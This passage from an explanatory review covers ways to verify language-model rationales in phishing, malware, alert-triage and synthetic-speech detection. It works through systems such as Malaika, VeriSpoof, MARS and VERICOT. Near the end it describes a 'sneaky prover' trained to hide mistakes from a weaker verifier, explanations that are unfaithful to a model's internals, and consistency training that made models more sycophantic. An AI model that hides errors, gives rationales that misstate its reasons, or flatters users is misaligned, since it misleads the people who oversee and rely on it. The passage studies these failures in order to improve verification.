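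In Malaika, an agent called the Explorer starts from a suspicious function and proposes what the app is doing. It can request summaries of the function and its surrounding class, and a list of the functions that call it. A second agent, the Reviewer, checks whether the evidence supports the proposal. If it doesn't, the Explorer has to continue investigating. The report includes only findings that the Reviewer accepts.

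The Explorer can also search MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It does so only after it has identified a specific behaviour. This order is sensible because a model that starts with a technique's name may look for code that fits it. The Reviewer rejects a technique's name if the Explorer did not retrieve the entry or cannot connect it to what the code does.

Qian and colleagues report that Malaika wrote better reports on the MalEval apps than earlier systems based on language models. The division of roles improved the hypotheses, the program analysis helped to locate evidence, and the catalogue helped to name the behaviours. Malaika cost less to run than general coding agents and a larger share of its claims were right, though this does not mean that it found more of the malicious behaviour. The separate test of technique names covered only 20 apps.

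A human check is still needed because the Reviewer is a language model, and some of the evidence it reads is summaries written by a language model. If a summary misdescribes a function, the Explorer and the Reviewer can both accept the mistake, just as the outdated comment in the cache example misled both a model and its judge. Checking the catalogue can confirm that "capturing text messages" is a recognised technique, but only the app's code can show that this app does it.

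### What a reason for an alert has to match

Analysts in a security operations centre triage each alert by deciding whether to close it, investigate it or pass it to someone more senior. An alert usually contains little more than the rule that triggered it, the machine or account involved, and the time, so the analyst has to find the remaining evidence in logs and company records.

An assistant that does this work can therefore make a mistake before it writes any reasons. It may never request the record that would settle the case, or it may request the right record and misreport the result. An analyst who reads only the explanation can't tell either mistake from a sound investigation.

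Suppose an alert reports that a machine at Northfield visited the false payroll page. The assistant calls it a serious attack and writes:

> The machine is a workstation in the accounts department. No other machine has contacted this domain.

The company's list of equipment can show whether the first statement is true. In the earlier example, where the visitor was Northfield's own security scanner, a single lookup would have shown that the alert was harmless.

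The second statement is harder to check because it claims that something did not happen. If a search of the logs finds no other visits, there may have been none, or the assistant may have misspelt the domain, searched the wrong week or used logs that leave out laptops at home. The analyst needs to see the search as well as its result.

A reviewing agent like Malaika's could help with some of these errors by comparing the statement about the workstation with the record the assistant retrieved. It would be less reliable at noticing a record that nobody had retrieved, unless it had its own access to the logs or a list of the checks such an alert requires. In the malware study, missing the decisive evidence was one of the two most common failures, even though the models worked from a fixed program.

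The 25 harmless apps in that study stood in for false alarms from an earlier detector, so the results give a rough idea of how well models dismiss alerts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best balance, with 88.0% of the harmless apps cleared and 89.7% of the malware kept. Apply those rates to 100,000 alerts of which 100 are real attacks:

| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 100 | 99,900 |
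| Left after the model's review | 90 | 11,988 |

The model closes most of the alerts, but 10 of those it closes are real attacks, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the alerts it leaves open is real. The rates for Android apps may not carry over to alerts, and newer models may do better. Even so, the calculation shows that the explanations for closed alerts need checking most. The 10 missed attacks are among about 88,000 closed alerts, and an analyst is unlikely to read many of the model's reasons for closing them. A team could check a random sample of those reasons against the logs.

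Analysts could read more explanations if they were shorter, like those from Zhao and colleagues' triage system, but it would be no easier to check whether the assistant had examined the relevant evidence.

### How much evidence a checker can still inspect

The tasks also differ in what survives until someone checks the reason:

| Task | Usually still available | Often missing or hidden |
|---|---|---|
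| Phishing | The email, its headers and the address behind each link | The page that the link opened |
| Malware | The app's file, which others can analyse again | Code that the app unpacks or downloads when it runs |
| Alerts | The logs and records that the company kept | Expired logs, and the state of the machine at the time |

Phishing pages disappear quickly. Ji and Kim collected 445,011 reported addresses with software that ran every minute, and a third of the sites were already unreachable. Cohen saved copies of the malicious pages for the same reason. If a model's reason for its verdict is that a page had a password prompt, a checker may need a screenshot from the moment of the verdict.

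An app's file doesn't change, so the reasons given for malware verdicts are the easiest to recheck months later. But in 41 of the 230 malicious apps in MalEval, the developers had packed the main code so that it appears only when the app runs. A reason based on the visible code can be accurate and still miss the attack.

The company decides how much of the evidence for an alert verdict to keep. If Northfield deletes its network logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives on day 31 can read the stated reason, that no other machine contacted the domain, but cannot confirm it.

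## How can a rationale be built so that its statements can be checked?

A rationale can be checked only if the evidence still exists and the statements are specific enough to compare with it. Developers can make statements specific by limiting a rationale to, for example, fixed fields or steps that translate into logic. Software can then check many of the statements without relying on the model's judgment. However, the statement that decides the label is usually the hardest for software to check, and several designs rely on the model to judge it.

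### Fixed fields with a checker for each

Xiao and Dang (2026), in *VeriSpoof*, describe a language model that takes an eight-second window of speech and decides whether any of it is synthetic. It writes its rationale in fixed fields, and each kind of statement has its own checker:

| Statement | What the checker compares it with | Available for a new recording? |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness, background noise, frequency range, distortion | Measurements of the audio | Yes |
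| Added noise, echo or compression | A log of how the researchers altered the recording | Usually not |
| Where the synthetic speech starts and ends | Labels that mark the synthetic parts | No |
| The type of system that produced it | Records about that system | No |

The verdict comes last, and it is "fake" if the model has named at least one synthetic stretch and "genuine" otherwise. The statements that software can check on any new recording therefore do not affect the verdict. It depends on the stated location, which can be checked only if someone has already marked the synthetic stretches. Xiao and Dang have these labels for their test recordings, but an analyst with a suspicious voice message does not. The rationale may still help the analyst by showing where to listen, although Xiao and Dang did not test this with people.

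In one 3.4-second recording, someone had replaced a single word with synthetic speech. Asked for a verdict alone, the model gave the recording a 9% probability of being fake. When it wrote a rationale first, it placed synthetic speech between 1.60 and 2.24 seconds and called the recording fake. The label puts the edit between 1.54 and 2.05 seconds, so the overlap is

time in both stretches / time in either stretch = (2.05 − 1.60) / (2.24 − 1.54) = 0.64.

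The rationale also included the claim that the recording lacked high frequencies, but the measurement showed that they were present. An analyst without the label would see this failed check, several passed checks on loudness and noise, and no result for the location. If the analyst discarded the rationale because of the failed check, they would also discard a correct verdict.

Xiao and Dang checked the model's statements about 500 recordings from each test set. The model was right about loudness at least 95% of the time and about background noise 88% to 99% of the time, though the margins allowed were generous, at 5 decibels for loudness and 10 for noise. It named the correct frequency range 64% to 91% of the time. The locations it gave for edits overlapped with the labels by about 0.6 when a recording had one or a few edits, but by 0.25 to 0.31 when it had many short ones.

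Writing the rationale first raised accuracy from 78.4% to 99.6% on PartialEdit, a collection of recordings like the one above, and from 85.8% to 97.4% on speech from unfamiliar generators. On most other sets it made little difference, and on a few it lowered accuracy slightly. The PartialEdit result may be partly due to the training data. Xiao and Dang used partly synthetic recordings to teach the model to write rationales, but they trained it to answer immediately mostly on recordings that were entirely real or entirely fake.

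They also trained the model to give a verdict that matches the location stated in its rationale. In a fifth of the training rationales, they reversed the location, for example by replacing a stretch with "none", and trained the model only on the verdict that fit the reversed location. When they later reversed the location in wording the model had not seen in training, the verdict changed to match in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.8% without this training. Contradicting the statements about loudness or noise never changed the verdict.

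This is strong evidence that the verdict depends on the stated location. But the model has learned a rule simple enough for a one-line program to apply. Like other tests that edit the reasoning, this test also does not show why the model wrote that location. If the location is wrong, the verdict will be wrong too.

The system can also compare two recordings, but one field in its rationale for these comparisons is hardly a reason. In an example from the paper, the model correctly classified two recordings as coming from different systems, but it misidentified how both systems worked. The statement supporting this verdict was that the recordings' hidden "fingerprints" differed. An analyst cannot measure these fingerprints, and the statement mostly repeats the verdict.

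### Three statements about Dana's email

A phishing detector could use the same design. For Dana's email, it might fill in these three fields:

| Statement | Checker | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| The link displays the portal's address but opens northfield-pay-verify. | Software reads both addresses from the message source and compares them. | True or false |
| Northfield does not own northfield-pay-verify. | Software looks up the domain in the company's own list and in the registration record. | True, false or no record |
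| The sender wants to steal Dana's bank details. | None. An analyst has to judge it. | Not checked |

No program can settle the last statement. Software can confirm that the message asks for bank details, but a real payroll department might ask for them too. Developers could replace the statement with a rule, such as "a message is phishing if it asks for bank details through a domain the company does not own". The rule would catch Dana's email, but it would also flag a legitimate message from a payroll firm that Northfield hired last week and has not yet added to its list.

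The screen should therefore show the result beside each statement, much like the visible notes in Zhu and colleagues' rewriting experiment. A single "verified" badge would hide that nobody had checked the sender's intention.

Even a statement that passes its check may be irrelevant. Many mailing services replace the links in a newsletter with their own to count clicks, so the first statement is true of many legitimate emails. The list of fields can also be incomplete. If this detector has no field for attachments, an email with a legitimate link and a malicious attachment could pass every check and still infect Dana's computer.

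Passing the checks also doesn't show what determined the label. The statements about the link and the domain would pass even if the label depended on the word "verify".

### Scoring the claims with fixed rules

Developers can guarantee that the stated claims determine the verdict by taking the verdict away from the model. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, does this for malware. Software first extracts information from a Windows or Linux program without running it, such as the functions it uses, the text it contains and its digital signature. A language model then lists claims about the program. It puts each claim in one of eleven categories and rates its severity from 1 to 5. Fixed rules turn the list into a score:

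points for a claim = weight of its category × multiplier for its severity

score = sum of the points for all claims

Each model has its own threshold, which Choi set using 197 other programs. A score below the threshold means "benign", a score at least twice the threshold means "malicious", and anything between means "suspicious". Here is an invented program, scored with Choi's weights:

| Claim | Weight | Severity | Points |
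|---|---|---|---|
| It sets itself to start whenever the computer does | 2.0 | 4 (× 1.25) | 2.50 |
| It contains the address of an unknown server | 1.0 | 3 (× 1.00) | 1.00 |
| It has a trusted digital signature | −1.5 | 3 (× 1.00) | −1.50 |
| Total | | | 2.00 |

The program would be classified as suspicious if these claims came from Qwen3.5-397B, whose threshold is 1.75, but as benign if they came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose threshold is 6.1.

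An analyst can see exactly how each claim affected the verdict, and a company can change the weights and rescore old cases without running the model again. Choi recalculated all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. The labels depend heavily on the choice of rules, though, and the system's default rules gave the same label as the experiment's rules in only 49.5% of those cases.

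The rules do not check whether the claims are true, so an invented claim adds as many points as a true one. VERA's fixed rules, by contrast, at least compare a model's record with the code. In an optional second step, a language model marks which claims the evidence supports, but the scoring rules in this experiment ignored those marks. Choi also didn't have experts validate the claims.

The design also made the verdicts less accurate. Choi tested it on 1,195 programs, about half of them malicious, and compared it with asking the same models for a label directly. These results count a program as correctly classified if it was harmless and labelled benign, or malicious and labelled suspicious or malicious:

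| Model | Direct label | Scored claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 points |

Poorly chosen thresholds explain only part of the gap. Even when Choi used the correct labels to pick the best thresholds, direct labels still scored higher for every model, by 2.2 to 16.1 points of balanced accuracy. One likely problem is that adding up points treats every claim separately. Recording keystrokes and contacting a server may each be innocent, but a program that does both deserves more suspicion than the two scores added together.

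The direct labels may also have benefited from shortcuts. In this collection, the type of processor a program was built for was enough to separate malware from harmless software with a balanced accuracy of 87% on Windows and 84% on Linux. A direct label can depend on such a clue without showing it. But direct labels still did better on average when Choi compared only programs built for the same type of processor, so this shortcut can't explain the whole difference.

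Scored claims were also easier to disrupt. When Choi removed some of the indicators from the evidence, recall fell by 29.2 points with scored claims and by 10.0 points with direct labels. Gemma3-27B, one of the withdrawn models, was the exception to the overall pattern. It raised so many false alarms when it gave labels directly that scoring its claims was 16.3 points more accurate.

### Translating the steps into logic

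A list of separate claims also doesn't show how one leads to another. DAGVul makes a model name the earlier steps that each step relies on, but its fixed rule only checks that the steps connect. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, try to test whether each step really follows. Their system takes a question, any documents that come with it and a finished chain of thought, and then handles each step like this:

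1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula. If it can't, the system marks the step as untranslatable.
2. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, compares the step with everything accepted so far. If they contradict each other, the step fails. If the step follows, it passes.
3. If the step neither follows nor conflicts, the language model looks for an unstated premise in the question, in the documents or in common sense.
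4. The solver checks that the premise is consistent with the accepted statements and that the step now follows. If no premise is sufficient, the system marks the step as ungrounded.

The whole chain passes only if every step does. In the paper's example, a document grants a benefit to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. The chain of thought includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". This doesn't follow from the accepted statements, because none of them connects a person's age with their year of birth. The language model therefore supplies a premise:

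age in a given year ≤ that year − year of birth

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now passes. If the step had been that Charlie was at most 15, it would have failed. Feng and colleagues call this a contradiction, but someone who is at most 18 can still be 15 or younger, so by their own definitions the step would be ungrounded.

Stating premises explicitly could help an analyst check a rationale. Suppose a detector labels Dana's email as phishing and gives the reason that the link opens a domain Northfield does not own. That conclusion needs a premise, such as "any message that asks for bank details through a domain the company does not own is phishing". If the rationale includes this premise, the analyst may remember the new payroll firm and reject the premise.

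Feng and colleagues tested chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on puzzles with invented rules, biomedical questions and tax law. The last column here is worked out from their published rates:

| Task | Chains that passed | Right answers among chains that passed | Right answers among chains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
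| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

The third column, labelled "precision", measures how often a chain that passed had the right answer, not how often its reasoning was sound. A pass was a useful sign of a right answer on the puzzles, but a very weak one on the biomedical questions, where three quarters of the chains failed.

The solver is independent of the language model, but it works with material that a language model supplies. When the researchers switched off the search for premises, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%, so most of the chains that passed seem to have relied on premises from a language model. Another language model judged 84% to 93% of the commonsense premises acceptable and found 87% to 96% of the premises from the question or documents well supported. The solver can detect the remaining premises only if they conflict with something it has already accepted. Feng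 and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also mistranslate a step, in which case the solver's proof applies to a different statement from the one in the rationale.

They also showed the model its failed checks and asked it to revise its reasoning. On the puzzles, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to about 60%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to about 74%. On the other two tasks, the pass rate rose by 8 to 12 points and accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points. The revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify without improving the answers. On the puzzles, a pass also became a slightly weaker sign of a right answer, with precision falling from 94.1% to about 90%.

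### Why internal knowledge may not reach the text

A developer can also use a checker during training so that the model might learn to write better rationales on its own. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on chains of thought that had passed their checks. Its accuracy on the puzzles was 51.1%, compared with 47.3% for a copy trained on randomly chosen chains.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, applied the pressure inside the model instead. Their models received a piece of code, then wrote a short explanation in prose and a set of structured claims, such as how the running time grows with the length of the input. A program supplied the correct values for those claims. During training, a small classifier read the model's internal states (the numbers it computes while processing the explanation) and tried to predict the program's values from them. The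 model was trained to make this prediction easier:

total loss = error in predicting the next word + λ₁ × error in the structured claim + λ₂ × error of the classifier

The classifier could eventually recover the correct values 98.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a model without this training. For one input, selection sort, the structured claims were correct, but the prose explanation described code that adds up a list in a single pass, with a running time that grows in proportion to the list's length. Selection sort repeatedly searches a list for its smallest remaining item, so its running time actually grows with the square of the length. In a follow-up with GPT-2, the explanations gave the correct running time in only about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

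Suppose, as a simplified case, that the internal state consists of two numbers. The part of the model that chooses the next word uses only the first number, while the classifier uses only the second. Training can then store the correct running time in the second number without changing any words. Real internal states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they can hold plenty of information that never affects the text. The classifier's training never rewards the model for writing a true sentence, though it may change some words by accident because both parts use the same states.

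Ananthula and Kumarappan raised λ₂, which controls the classifier's influence, from 1 to 10,000, but the quality of the prose stayed the same. The classifier was already making almost no errors after one pass through the training data, so the larger weight had almost no error to multiply.

The explanations were wrong partly because the researchers had deliberately trained the models on explanations that did not match the code. The models were also tiny by current standards. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a commercial model's explanations contradict the information inside it, but it shows that finding the right information inside a model doesn't establish that its rationale is true.

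VeriSpoof has a milder version of the same problem. On recordings with many short edits, a small classifier that read the model's internal states located the synthetic speech with F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.82, which correspond to overlaps of roughly 0.59 and 0.69. The locations the model wrote had overlaps of only 0.25 and 0.31. Xiao and Dang conclude that the model encoded the information but had difficulty expressing it in words.

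### Rewarding the explanation itself

Training has to reward a rationale's text to improve it. Yu and colleagues' SR and CIR rewards do this, but neither depends on whether the reasons are true. An earlier approach, the prover–verifier game, rewards text that helps a weaker reader judge the answer. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applies it to school maths problems. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, tries to tell right ones from wrong ones. The prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts its correct solutions in a helpful role or its wrong solutions in a sneaky role. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution.

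As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The game can therefore make good solutions easier to check, but it also produces a model skilled at hiding mistakes. It requires problems with known answers. It also rewards solutions a verifier can follow, and the reasoning in these may differ from the reasons that led the prover to its answer.

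More recent proposals reward explanations that match the model's behaviour. In *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), the authors argue that developers should stop judging each output by itself and train models to be consistent across related inputs. For a chain of thought, the test starts with the factor that the model called decisive. Software or another model changes that factor, the original model answers again, and a judge decides whether the stated reasoning explains the two answers:

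φ = 0 if the reasoning explains how the answers compare, and −1 if it does not

training goal = usual objective + λ × average of φ

When Northfield's engineers repaired the address and link cited in the rationale, the detector still output "phishing", so it would score −1 here. Hase and Potts (2026) also reward explanations that predict how a model will behave on altered inputs, using the prediction test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* as a training signal.

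The detector could earn a better score by giving the word "verify" as its reason, which would make the rationale an accurate account of a poor method, or by starting to rely on the address and the link, which would make its method match the rationale. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these changes. Pres and colleagues welcome both, but a company that wants a good phishing filter should prefer the second.

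Training for consistency can also reward useless behaviour. A detector that labels every email legitimate, with an explanation stating that it always does so, is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest training for consistency alongside the usual objectives. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with the user. They propose a research programme but report no experiments of their own to support it, and they leave open how much such training might reduce accuracy.

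They expect language models to serve as judges, because recognising an inconsistency is easier than writing a consistent answer. That is plausible when the inconsistency is between two labels. Deciding whether a rationale "explains" a change is harder, and Young's judges disagreed widely about a similar question even though they read the same texts.

Like NeuroFaith, the test covers only the factors the rationale names, so it can miss an influence the rationale leaves out. It also can't be applied to some invented reasons. If the rationale cites a macro in an attachment that does not exist, there is no macro to remove, but a simple program can check whether there is an attachment.
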